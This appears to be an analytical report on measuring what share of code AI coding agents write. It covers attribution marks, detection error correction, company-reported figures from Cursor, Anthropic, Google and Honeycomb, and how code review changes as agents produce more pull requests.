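Counting pull requests gives a corrected typo the same weight as a new payment system. Counting lines takes size into account, but one large file can dominate the total. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, sampled 41 commits by the OpenHands agent. The median commit added 52 lines, while one added 143,802. A count of added lines also leaves out deletions, and deleting code is often the better change.

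Counting commits mostly measures how often a person or agent saves work. If each cloud agent's pull request in the example held six commits and every other pull request held two, the unedited agent pull requests would account for 240 of 400 commits, or 60%. If the company combined each pull request's commits into one when merging, the share would return to 40%.

The share depends on the stage measured, because many pull requests never merge. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) tracks agents in public repositories and reports that 91.5% of Claude Code's pull requests merged, compared with 43.3% for Google's Jules. In the example, cloud agents opened 100 of the 150 pull requests, or 66.7%. If half of the agents' pull requests merged and all of the others did, the agents' share of merged pull requests would be 50%. Deployed code is closest to what customers use, but one deployment can contain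 many pull requests, and some of their code may be switched off. A company also has to decide whether to count changes that are later reverted.

A company can report a higher share by choosing which repositories to count. If agents produce 90 of 100 changes in a documentation repository and 10 of 400 in the payments code, their share is 90% in the documentation repository but 20% across both. Researchers also limit which projects they count, for good reasons. Khosravani and Mockus found that commits attributed to AI grew from 1.6% of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, but only among projects that had at least one such commit. Including the other projects would lower both figures.

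Unusual events, such as an agent renaming a function in 200 repositories on one day, can distort the share measured over a short time window. Short windows can also favour changes that merge quickly. Amplifying's median times to merge range from 11 minutes for Codex to 4.3 hours for Cursor. If a company counts only pull requests opened and merged this week, it will miss human changes that spend several days in review. Counting by merge date avoids this problem.

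The last choice is how to count agent-written pull requests that people edited. Under a strict rule, one human-written line removes an entire 500-line pull request from the numerator, while a count of individual lines removes only that line. If people wrote 20 of the 200 lines in each edited pull request in the example, agents wrote the other 180 in each, or 1,800 in total. Counting those lines raises the cloud agents' share of all lines from 15.3% to 29.0%.

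Some tools also ignore small edits. *Tracybot* (2026) describes a system that compares the old and new versions of each edited block and still attributes the block to the agent if their similarity score is above 0.75. This rule is sensible for finding the prompt behind a line of code, because a developer who renames a variable hasn't replaced the agent's work. But the edited line contains some human-written code, so a company that uses this rule should disclose that it does.

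Edits are common enough for the strict rule to matter. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Claude Code in which 45.1% of merged pull requests underwent further changes. Changes the agent made itself would not disqualify a pull request under this rule, so a company has to record who made each change.

### The marks that agents leave

To count agents' changes, a company first has to identify them. A cloud agent may commit code or open pull requests under its own account. Khosravani and Mockus checked 92 commits identified by account in each of two collections of public code, and all came from agents. But searching for Claude Code's account found only 28,154 (3.3%) of the 850,157 Claude Code commits that their combined methods found. Most of the others were marked only in the commit message.

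Some agents also open pull requests under their user's own account and identify themselves only in the description, as *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out.

Many agents add a trailer, a line of structured text at the end of a commit message, such as "Co-authored-by: Cursor". Horikawa and colleagues note that users can replace Claude Code's trailer with any text, that users and administrators can turn Cursor's off, and that Visual Studio Code changed its default trailer setting for Copilot in three consecutive releases. A share measured by counting trailers could therefore fall sharply after a software update even if developers were using agents as much as before.

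A search for commits by Cursor's agents has to recognise several marks. In *Autonomous Commit Attribution*, a thread on its forum, Cursor explains that its local agents add the trailer "Made-with: Cursor", which users can turn off, while its cloud agents add Cursor as a co-author. *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*, a thread about a version from June 2026, describes commits that list the cloud agent as the author and the user as the co-author. Measuring the autonomous share requires separating cloud agents from local ones, and these marks can do that if the search recognises both cloud arrangements. According to *Attribution settings not working*, each of Cursor's local tools also has its own attribution setting, so two developers at one company may leave different marks.

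Name searches can also mistake people for agents, since Claude is a common first name. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, searched for agents in the commits behind published security warnings. Their search linked 498 warnings to agents, but they discarded 29 of these because the matched name belonged to a person.

Branch names are another clue, because agents often start them with a prefix such as "codex/" or "cursor/". But users can change some of these prefixes. A developer can also continue an agent's branch on her own computer, and the prefix doesn't show who wrote the later changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) treats this case as indeterminate.

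#### What a squash merge removes

A squash merge replaces all the commits in a pull request with one new commit on the main branch. Suppose an agent makes five commits under its own name and a developer makes a sixth. After the squash, the main branch has one commit, which may carry only the developer's name. The commit message may or may not keep the agent's trailer, and the main branch's history no longer shows who wrote which lines.

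Searching only commits can miss almost all the repositories where an agent is used. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit search with AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests from public repositories. AIDev contains 84,704 repositories with pull requests from Codex, but their search found Codex in only 37 of them. Over the same months, counting only pull requests missed 79% of the repositories in which they found commits by Claude Code, which often commits directly. A company that uses both products would need to search both commits and pull requests and remove duplicates.

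#### Service records and transcripts

A company that runs cloud agents has better evidence than an outside researcher. The agent service can list every run with its branch and pull request, whatever name appears on the commit. To find later edits, the company can compare the agent's last version with the code that merged. It must then separate a person's edits from other differences, such as those caused by an automatic formatter or newer code on the main branch.

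Transcripts help measure the share of code produced without a human author because they record the agent's own edits. They may miss edits a person makes after taking over the virtual machine through remote desktop. Auditors also can't use transcripts that a company has deleted.

#### Guessing from the code itself

If an agent leaves no mark, a company might try to recognise its work by style. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the agents' signatures and tested whether software could still identify the agents' commits. Their best detector had an 86% chance of ranking a random agent commit above a random human one. However, only 5.9% of the commits in the tests were by agents, and at most 33% of the commits that any detector flagged had originally carried an agent's signature. Rarity also causes many false alarms in the detection of harmful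 runs.

Some of the detectors' apparent errors may have been correct classifications, because the researchers labelled any commit without an agent signature as human. Even so, the method is too unreliable to produce a share for publication. The detectors relied heavily on the length of commit messages, which had a median of 73 words in Claude Code's commits and 10 in people's. They are therefore more likely to mistake a developer who writes long messages for an agent, and they could miss an agent instructed to keep its messages short.

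### Correcting for missed and false detections

A company can correct a count if it knows how often its search makes mistakes. Let *p* be the true share of changes from agents and *o* the share that the search flags. Let *s* be the detection rate, which is the fraction of agents' changes that the search finds, and *f* the fraction of other changes that it wrongly flags. The flagged changes consist of real detections and false ones:

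*o* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*o* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example week, suppose a search for cloud agents' marks flags 41 of the 100 pull requests. Earlier checks showed that the search finds 80% of cloud agents' pull requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The corrected share is (0.41 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 50%, which matches the 50 pull requests that cloud agents actually made. The marks don't show whether a person edited a pull request. If a sample of the cloud agents' pull requests shows that 80% had no human edits, the autonomous share is 50% × 80%, or 40%.

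The result depends heavily on *s*. Suppose the company estimated *s* from 50 known agent pull requests, of which the search found 40. The 95% confidence interval for *s* is about 67% to 89%, so the corrected share could be between about 45% and 60%. A larger sample would narrow this range. If *s* is only slightly larger than *f*, small errors make the result meaningless, and the company needs a better search.

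Published error rates often measure something other than *f*, the fraction of non-agent changes that the search flags. Robbes and colleagues measured the fraction of flags that were wrong. They checked about 400 flagged commits and about 400 flagged pull requests by hand, and found eight clear errors among the commits and one among the pull requests. A company that knows *q*, the fraction of its flags that are correct, can use *p* = *oq*/*s*. In the example, 40 of the 41 flags are correct, so the formula also gives 50%.

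Checking flagged changes can't reveal how many agent changes the search missed. Outside researchers rarely know *s* because nobody can list all the unmarked commits that agents made, which is why Khosravani and Mockus call their count a lower bound. A company can estimate *s* by taking known agent changes from its service records and measuring what share of them the search finds. It should do this separately for each product, because a rate measured on Cursor's cloud agents is a poor estimate for Claude Code on a laptop.

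Estimating *f* requires a sample of changes that people are known to have made without an agent. The absence of an agent's mark doesn't prove this. Horikawa and colleagues report that 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human in AIDev contained explicit agent identifiers. If a company used all of these pull requests as its human sample, it would count correct detections of agent work as false ones.

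### Jellyfish's definition and the methods of repository research

Jellyfish, which sells software that measures the work of engineering teams, publishes regular figures on agents. In its August 2026 report, it counts a pull request as agent-generated if an agent opened it or is the "committing user" for at least one of its commits. A pull request with 500 lines from a developer and one small fix committed by an agent therefore counts as agent-generated. A pull request written entirely by a local agent doesn't count if the developer opened it and committed the code under her own name.

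In the example week, this definition gives 50% if the local agents' commits carry developers' names, and up to 80% if they carry the agents' names. Counting dependency bots as agents would add another five points. Jellyfish doesn't say in the report how it treats these bots, but it included tools such as the security product Snyk in an earlier analysis.

That analysis, Jellyfish's *How Prevalent is Autonomous Agent Use?*, also used a different definition, counting pull requests that an agent had merged, which could include code that a person wrote alone. Comparing the two sets of figures would mix a real change in how companies use agents with a change in what Jellyfish counts. Jellyfish also publishes an "AI Code Percentage", the AI-assisted share of added lines in merged pull requests. In the example, this could be as high as 76.3%, depending on how Jellyfish separates assisted lines from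 others in the same pull request.

Jellyfish's definition is reasonable for measuring how widely agents take part in pull requests. It doesn't measure the autonomous share, because it doesn't exclude changes that people partly wrote.

Robbes and colleagues describe their method in more detail and count AI-assisted commits instead. They identify these commits by searching for files, authors, branch names and pull request labels associated with agents. If a pull request appears to come from an agent, they also mark its author's commits within it, which lets them find Codex's work when the commits carry no sign of it. When someone has squashed a pull request into one commit, they mark the whole commit even though a person may have written part of it.

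The researchers leave out ordinary bots, merge commits, reverts and routine version updates. For each project, they divide AI-assisted commits by all AI-assisted and human commits since the project first adopted an agent. Starting on that date gives a higher share than using the project's whole history would. Their best-known result, that 22% to 29% of projects use coding agents, counts projects rather than commits. A project qualifies if it has one agent's configuration file or one commit marked as AI-assisted, so the figure doesn't measure how much of its code agents wrote.

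Because the evidence is uneven, Amplifying labels its figures "exact" for agents that work through their own bot or workflow and "estimate" for those whose work it infers from public signals. It lists other agents as having no public signature. It warns that large estimates can vary by 30% to 40% between runs. A company that uses several agents could label its own figures the same way instead of adding them into one total.

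### Formats that record who wrote each line

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if tools recorded the origin of code as agents wrote it. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a shared format for this. Each record names a version of the code, a file, a range of lines and the type of contributor, which can be human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. To find who wrote a line, a developer would take three steps:

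1. Use the version control system's "blame" command to find the version that last changed the line.
2. Open the record for that version and file.
3. Find the range that contains the line.

The format is still a proposal, at version 0.1.0. It doesn't specify where tools should store the records or how they should update them after a rebase or merge, which is often when attribution goes wrong. The "mixed" label covers both an agent's code that a person edited and a person's code that an agent edited. A company could exclude mixed ranges from its autonomous share, but it couldn't tell from the label how much of them the agent wrote. In April 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks reported early interest from some teams and rated the format "Assess", its label for something worth exploring.

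Git AI, an open-source tool that is now part of OpenAI, records which lines an agent changed after each of its edits. When the developer commits, the tool attaches this record as a git note, which is stored separately and leaves the commit unchanged. It rewrites the notes after a squash or rebase, but doesn't support some other operations. The project's developers describe trying to detect AI code afterwards as an "anti-pattern", and the weak results from style detectors support that view. OpenAI also sells a coding agent, so companies that compare agents from several vendors should check the tool's accuracy themselves.

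Other proposals keep more context. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) suggests adding headers to each commit message, or to a git note, to record the tool, model, prompts and role of the AI. The role could be "code-generation" or "explanation", which would help separate agents that wrote code from those that gave advice. Birkholz and Heldt's draft standard, *draft birkholz verifiable agent conversations* (2026), combines file attribution with a record of the session that produced the files. The Linux kernel project has its own "Assisted-by" trailer. Cursor acknowledged in *Fix auto commit ammend of cursor to match Linux kernel recommendations* that its trailers didn't match the kernel's format.

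None of these records is proof by itself. Segal and colleagues point out that people supply Git's author information themselves and nobody verifies it. A trailer or note is also unreliable if anyone with write access can change it. A company could reduce the risk by having the agent service sign each record, but a signature would not identify human code that someone pasted into a prompt.

### What a company should state with its figure

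For anyone to check an autonomous share, the company should publish at least:

- what it counts as an agent's change, and which human edits disqualify one;
- the unit and stage, such as merged pull requests or deployed lines;
- the repositories it includes, and how it treats dependency bots, generated files and reverts;
- the start and end dates, and whether it counts changes by the date they opened or merged;
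- the numerator and denominator as well as the percentage;
- the signals it used to identify agents, with the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the size of the samples behind them;
- any change in the definition since its last figure.

For the example week, the company could report: "We merged 100 pull requests into the main branches of all our repositories from 1 to 7 June, including 5 from dependency bots and excluding none. Cloud agents produced 40 of these, and no person edited their code before the merge. These 40 contained 2,000 of the 13,100 added lines. We identified them from our agent service's records and compared the agent's last version of each one with the merged code." An auditor with access to the repositories and the service records could then repeat the count.

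## What companies report about the share

None of the best-known company figures comes with all of these details. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, comes closest, and its reported share depends heavily on the measure used. According to Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, at least 82.6% of the company's new lines of code in June 2026 showed some sign of AI use, but its unattended coding agent produced only 8.4% of that month's merges.

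The table lists these two figures with others from Cursor, Stripe, Anthropic and Google. One Anthropic figure comes from the company's *When AI builds itself* and the other from an interview Willison published. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the company's figure, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Every figure is self-reported, and Cursor, Anthropic and Google sell coding agents. A monorepo is a single repository that holds code for many projects.

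| Company and date | Figure and unit | Numerator | Denominator | Source | Left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, December 2025 | About 10% of merged pull requests | Those that cloud agents authored | Merges to Cursor's monorepo | Hogan and Saripalli | Counts; human edits |
| Cursor, February 2026 | Over 30% of merged pull requests | Those that cloud agents created | Merges "at Cursor" | Nelle and Robbins | Repositories; period; counts; human edits |
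| Cursor, about the same time | 35% of merged pull requests | Those that cloud agents created | Cursor's internal merges | Truell | Repositories; period; counts; human edits |
| Cursor, July 2026 | More than half of merged pull requests | Those that cloud agents wrote | Merges to Cursor's monorepo | Hogan and Saripalli | Counts; human edits |
| Stripe, 2026 | Over 1,300 merged pull requests a week | Those from Minions with no human-written code | None | Stripe | Total merges |
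| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% of merged code | Code that Claude authored | All code merged into Anthropic's codebase | Anthropic | How closely people directed Claude |
| Anthropic's product engineers, July 2026 | 65% of pull requests | Those that Claude Tag landed | The team's product pull requests | Willison | Counts; period; human edits |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% of new code | AI-generated code | All new code | Semafor | Unit; types of AI tool; human edits |
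| Honeycomb, June 2026 | At least 82.6% of new lines | Lines with AI attribution | New lines in its monorepo | Honeycomb | How many of these lines people typed |
| Honeycomb, June 2026 | 8.4% of merges | 70 merges by its unattended agent | Merges over four weeks, without dependency bots | Honeycomb | Human edits during review |

### Cursor's rise from a tenth to more than half

Cursor's December and July figures are the safest to compare because both describe the monorepo. The cloud agents' share grew about fivefold over those seven months. The July figure of 56% comes from a secondary summary, 0dev's *Cursor AI Reports 56% of Merged Pull Requests Now Generated by Cloud*, and Hogan and Saripalli don't give it in their text. Their chart shows a seven-day rolling share, which one unusual week could change.

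The February figures may cover more than the monorepo, since "the PRs we merge at Cursor" could include smaller repositories. If agents do a larger share of the work in the monorepo than elsewhere, a line drawn through all the points exaggerates the growth after February. Truell's 35% is consistent with "more than 30%", but neither figure has a date range.

Cursor also doesn't say how often people changed the agents' code before it merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined 3,940 pull requests opened by agents and found that only 54.1% consisted entirely of commits by agents. If the same were true at Cursor, a share of 56% would correspond to an autonomous share of about 30%. Cursor's real rate could be well above or below that, because its engineers know the product better than most people and its agents can test their own work.

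Hogan and Saripalli write that cloud agents "now author a majority of the code we ship", but their figure counts pull requests, so it doesn't support this claim. At Honeycomb, the unattended agent's first 96 merges added about 5,500 lines, or 57 each, while the repository grew by more than 200,000 lines over roughly the same period.

### Unattended work and any use of AI

Stripe's count is the strictest, because it excludes any change with human-written code. But it doesn't give a share without the total number of merges. Stripe's 1,300 weekly merges would be 26% of 5,000 total weekly merges, or 6.5% of 20,000. The increase from 1,000 to 1,300 doesn't show that the share rose, since Stripe's other merges may have grown just as fast.

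Honeycomb's 8.4% also measures unattended work. An engineer starts each run from a ticket or by mentioning the agent in a review, and nobody directs the agent while it writes the code. The agent made 3 merges in April, 13 in May and 70 in the four weeks of June that Honeycomb counted.

Anthropic's 65% is harder to classify. A team can tell Claude Tag, an agent that works in Slack, to watch a channel for bug reports and propose a fix for each one. But Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison that a large percentage of sessions involve several people. In her example, she asks for a feature, designers look at a recording and suggest changes, and engineers finish the work. So the 65% includes some closely guided changes. Wu also said the figure covers only her product engineering team, not all of Anthropic.

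The other large percentages count any code written by AI. Anthropic's figure of over 80% would include code that Claude wrote on a laptop while a developer watched every step. Google's series began at 25% in October 2024, before coding agents were a recognised type of product, so it must include older tools such as autocomplete.

Honeycomb's 82.6% is broad too. Honeycomb calls the figure a floor because some engineers turn off the marks that Claude Code leaves. One heavy user ran 22 sessions in 30 days, but no commit showed it. By searching old branches and usage records, Honeycomb found AI use in 474 of 7,952 pull requests that its first search had missed. However, its method appears to attribute every line in a pull request to AI if AI was involved anywhere in the pull request's history, so the figure could also include lines that people typed.

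Honeycomb's June merges show how large the gap between these two kinds of measure can be. The 70 unattended merges imply a total of about 830. Another 211, about 25%, had no sign of AI use, which leaves about two thirds that came from people working with AI. If Google and Anthropic have a similar mix, most of their AI-written code also comes from sessions that a person directs, but neither company publishes the breakdown.

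#### Anthropic's merges since May

Anthropic's figure of over 80% dates from May 2026, and its software development has changed a lot since then. GitLab (2026) reports that daily merges to Anthropic's monorepo grew from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. GitLab sells software for storing and tracking code, known as source control, and cited the increase to argue that companies need a new kind of source control.

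If people still made no more than 2,500 merges a day, agents would have made more than 90% of the September merges. That is plausible, because Anthropic built a source control system for repositories where nearly all the programs that connect are agents. But GitLab reports only the total number of merges, not who made them. Agents may also have divided the same work into many more merges.

### Estimates from outside the companies

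All of Jellyfish's data comes from customers of its measurement software. It covers more than 1,300 companies, 276,000 engineers and 99 million pull requests. In Jellyfish's August 2026 report, agents account for 48% of pull requests at "top adopters", but that figure is a poor guide to a typical company. Jellyfish advertises these pull requests as "opened by agents", although its definition is broader.

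Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found a much lower figure when they analyzed Jellyfish data from more than 700 companies. Agents were responsible for 10.8% of pull requests in March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, even though about 95% of the companies had already introduced coding agents. Some of the gap between 10.8% and 48% probably reflects growth between March and the summer, and some exists because the 48% figure covers only top adopters.

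News reports sometimes confuse a share of companies with a share of code. Jellyfish found that 64% of companies produce most of their code with AI assistance, but TechRadar misstated this in the headline *Nearly two-thirds of all code is now AI-generated*. If all the companies produced the same amount of code, and those 64% used AI for 51% of theirs while the rest used none, only about 33% of all code would be AI-assisted.

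#### What GitHub can see

GitHub has the broadest data because it hosts the code. It published its annual Octoverse report on 28 October 2026. According to @IT's Japanese summary, *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), pull requests that began as an agent's draft rose from 17% of the total in March to more than 40% in September. There were about 110 million of these pull requests in September, six times as many as in March. GitHub excluded spam, its own staff and identifiable bots, and it seems to have included private repositories. It sells Copilot, so it benefits if agents look popular.

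These numbers imply that other pull requests also increased, from about 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. People may therefore be producing more changes even as their share falls, although some of the increase probably comes from agents that leave no identifying mark.

The same report gives very different figures for individual industries. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026) notes that construction had the highest share of pull requests opened by agents, at about 9%. GitHub based the industry figures on a sample of public repositories created since 2022 and seems to have used a narrower definition of agent activity.

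Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has published a much smaller count. ETN's Finnish article *Microsoftin data*, which covers data up to the first quarter of 2026, reports that agent-related pull requests rose from 83,000 to 2.3 million in ten months. GitHub's figures imply about 18 million in March alone. If both are monthly counts, they differ by a factor of about eight and must be based on different definitions.

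#### Samples of public code

Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) uses only public data. In a sample of 1,805 recent pull requests, the latest from 31 October, 21% carried an agent's mark. The margin of error would be about two percentage points if the sample were random, but the sample came from two short windows that may not be typical. Amplifying also found marks on 30.1% of pull requests across 32 programming languages in all of October. It treats its counts as minimums. Some of the report's text is out of date. It describes Codex as steady at 135,000 to 155,000 pull requests a week, but its table lists 318,000.

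Amplifying (2026) found that only 21 of the 1,805 pull requests, or 1.2%, came from Cursor's agents. Cursor's claim of more than half is about its own repository, so the two figures are compatible, but the difference shows how unusual that repository is. Amplifying can't detect work done in Cursor's editor that developers submit under their own names.

Robbes and colleagues studied 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% had adopted a coding agent by 21 February 2026. This range measures adoption, so it can't be compared with a share of code or pull requests, which measures output. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, which is also a measure of adoption.

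### Why the share can rise

Hogan and Saripalli attribute much of the rising share to the environment in which Cursor's agents work, so the increase doesn't necessarily show that agents are becoming more capable. Most of Cursor's developers use Macs, but its cloud machines run Linux, so the team first had to adapt its scripts and install missing software. Hogan and Saripalli write that cloud agents "began to add real value over local agents" once the team had built anydev, its tool for starting services. Cloud Doctor then helped keep the machines working.

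A better environment can raise cloud agents' share of pull requests in two ways. The same model completes more tasks when it can run and test its code, and engineers give cloud agents work they would previously have done with an agent on a laptop. The second effect only moves work from one AI tool to another. For example, suppose cloud agents wrote 10% of pull requests in December, local agents 60% and people 30%. If the split in July was 50%, 20% and 30%, the cloud agents' share rose fivefold while people's share stayed the same. Cursor publishes only the cloud agents' share, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase came from engineers switching from local agents.

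Cursor's account also doesn't show how much of the effect came from the environment and how much from the models, which improved over the same months. Honeycomb has better evidence that models matter. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Between January and March, the number of Honeycomb employees using Claude Code barely changed, from 59 to 64, but monthly sessions per user rose from 21 to 70. The share of new lines of code attributed to AI rose from 18% to 65%. Honeycomb says this happened because the same engineers stopped supervising each step.

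Cursor's customers changed their habits just as quickly later in the year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the share of developers who let Cursor's agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to about 40% in one month, around the time Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out.

Even at Honeycomb, other things changed at the same time. In January, the founders told staff to rebuild the product around AI, and the company moved engineers to new projects where AI could help more. New projects are usually easier for an agent than old code that many other systems depend on. Honeycomb says it can't isolate any single cause without a controlled experiment.

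Companies also push their engineers to use AI. In August 2025, Honeycomb's founders asked every employee to try to double their productivity within a year. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that Google considers AI use in some performance reviews. Meta wanted 65% of engineers on some teams to write more than 75% of their committed code with AI in the first half of 2026. An engineer with such a target has a reason to give an agent a job that would be quicker to do by hand.

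Smaller pull requests could also raise the share. If agents made 10 of 100 pull requests and then split the same work into 30, their share would rise from 10% to 25%. The available data doesn't suggest this is happening generally. Cursor reports that the median size of its users' pull requests has more than doubled since January 2026. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that the median pull request in 391 Java repositories changed 93 lines when an agent was involved and 52 when people worked alone. Neither source covers Cursor's own monorepo, where the agents may be doing different work.

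Some of the reported growth may come from better recording of AI use rather than more of it. Amplifying notes that Cursor signed almost none of its commits before February 2026 and then signed about a million a month. Honeycomb also keeps raising its estimates of past AI use as it finds pull requests it had wrongly attributed to humans.

### What the share does not measure

A company's share of merged pull requests leaves out agent runs that never led to one. Among Cursor's customers in June 2026, about a third of conversations in which a person sent a cloud agent only one message led to a pull request, and 67% of those pull requests merged. Only about 22% of these conversations produced merged code, although some may have been questions that didn't call for any. Of conversations with 12 or more turns, more than 80% led to a pull request and 59% of those merged, so about 47% or more produced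 merged code. The share also counts a change that took one message the same as one that took twelve.

The share also doesn't show whether a company is finishing more of its planned work. Anthropic says its typical engineer merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, according to AI Brief's *Claude now writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code* (2026). In Chen and Stratton's study, companies that introduced agents produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The researchers found no statistically significant change in how quickly those companies completed planned tasks and features, and the tasks hadn't become larger or more complex.

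## Review by people and by software, and how merged code holds up

Stripe's coding agents, called Minions, produce about 1,300 merged pull requests a week. If one person spent 15 minutes reviewing each one, an assumed figure, the reviews would take 325 hours, or the full working week of about eight engineers. Stripe's process takes longer because the engineer who started the run looks at the code before a colleague does. If both spent 15 minutes on each pull request, the reviews would take 650 hours.

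Engineers normally fit reviews around their other work. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, puts review at 10% to 15% of developers' hours in large organisations, or 4 to 6 hours of a 40-hour week. At that rate, 325 hours would use up a week's review time for 54 to 81 engineers, leaving none for code their colleagues wrote.

A company can get more code from agents by paying for more machines, but it can't add reviewer time as easily. It has to decide which changes people read, how closely they read them, and what to check with software instead.

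### Full review, review by risk and review of intent

Stripe has the most demanding rule of the companies described here, since people review all the code that Minions write. The rule probably limits the number of runs, because engineers gain little from starting runs whose results they have no time to check.

Reviewing by risk, as Cursor does when it automatically approves low-risk pull requests, lets people spend their time on the changes that could do the most harm. Suppose 400 of the 1,300 weekly pull requests are risky, and software correctly identifies 380 of them and approves the other 920 pull requests, including the 20 risky ones it missed. If people spend 30 minutes on each of the 380, review takes 190 hours, down from 325, and each of those changes gets twice as much review time.

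However, 20 risky changes now merge every week without a person reading them. People could also read a random 5% of the approved changes. This would take about 11 hours and catch only one of the 20 in an average week, but over several months it would show the company how often its software misjudges risk. A fixed rule that sends every change in certain folders, such as payments or login code, to a person is cruder than a model's judgment but harder to mislead.

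Reviewers can also read every change less closely. Anthropic recently replaced git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, with its own, Scion. Seven engineers used coding agents to build Scion and a new code review tool, and moved the company to both in five months. According to their account, *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, quoted in the blog Second Thoughts, team members still review every change, but they "examine the intent of the change as opposed to reading every line of code".

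The engineers often had to tell Claude "no". Claude sometimes broke a basic constraint of the system to follow a pattern that the team should never have allowed, or overcomplicated part of the system because of a hypothetical problem. Someone who knows the design can spot such mistakes without reading every line, but would probably miss a single wrong line where the intent is right, such as a label that reads "Found 1 errors".

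Anthropic relies on tests to catch faults of that kind. Its engineers call Scion one of the most thoroughly tested codebases they have worked on, though they are judging their own project. They also designed the system, so they were unusually well placed to judge whether a change fitted it. Reviewing intent would be riskier in an old codebase whose original designers had left.

### Testing merged code before deployment

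CI usually tests a pull request before it merges, but these tests become less reliable when merges are very frequent. By GitLab's count, Anthropic merged more than 30,000 changes a day in September 2026, or about one every three seconds. At that rate, roughly 200 other changes would merge into the main branch during a ten-minute test run. A change that passed its tests could fail when combined with any of them.

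A company can deal with this by testing again after the merge and deploying only a version that passes:

1. A change merges after a set of quick checks.
2. At regular intervals, software takes the latest version of the main branch and runs the full tests.
3. If the tests pass, that version can go to users.
4. If they fail, the software tests a version halfway between the last good one and the failing one, then keeps halving the range until it finds the change responsible.
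5. Someone, or an automated process, reverts that change.

With 200 changes in a batch, step 4 takes at most eight more test runs if a single change caused the failure and the test gives consistent results. How often a batch fails depends on the quick checks. If each change independently has a probability *p* of breaking a test, a batch of *n* changes passes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 200 changes, the probability of passing is about 82% if *p* is 0.1% and about 13% if *p* is 1%.

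This approach requires a lot of computing. According to the account that Second Thoughts quotes, Anthropic's CI system makes about 25 million copies of code a day, although that figure covers all its tests, not only those run after a merge. Testing after the merge also leaves faulty code in the main branch for a while, and other agents may build on it. It doesn't protect users if merging triggers deployment, so a company with that setup would first have to separate the two steps.

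### What review agents contribute

A review agent typically starts when someone opens or updates a pull request. It reads the diff, sometimes looks through the rest of the repository, and comments on particular lines. Some companies also let it approve changes.

Vendors report that review agents save a great deal of work. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report from Qodo, which sells a review agent, claiming that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments when such agents are in use. The figure is evidence that people wrote fewer comments, but not that the changes needed no comments.

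Developers often ignore review agents' comments. Chowdhury and colleagues also cite an analysis in which developers acted on 60% of comments from people and 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from agents. Ignored comments still take time to read. If an agent left five comments on each of Stripe's 1,300 weekly pull requests and each comment took a minute to assess, developers would spend about 108 hours a week on them, a third of the time full human review would take.

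In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) examined 7,416 comments that 29 review bots left on agents' pull requests. They had a model score each comment from 1 to 10, after checking its scores against their own on a sample of 200. The bots averaged 8.7 for conciseness but 6.9 for relevance. More than half of the comments fell into the category "Other", mostly remarks about configuration.

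When a pull request had more bot comments, the comments tended to be less relevant and the pull request took longer to merge. Both correlations were weak, at −0.20 and 0.19. A complicated change may attract more comments and also need more time, so the result doesn't show that limiting comments would speed up merging. Pull requests with more relevant comments were slightly less likely to be merged, possibly because the bots had found real problems.

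### A company that moved much of its review to software

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied how code review changed as agents came to write most of the code at an unnamed company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, which makes the results more credible than most company figures.

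By April 2026, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61. The table shows how review changed over the study.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
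| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These percentages don't reflect the growth in the number of pull requests. If the starting shares still applied in early 2025, the number of pull requests with written human comments rose by about two thirds even though their share nearly halved, so people at the company did more careful reviewing in total. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

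The typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout the study, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the records don't show which ones did and which came from someone who barely looked.

Other results suggest that reviewers gave agents' code some scrutiny. A study by He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. Waiting for overloaded reviewers could explain much of the delay.

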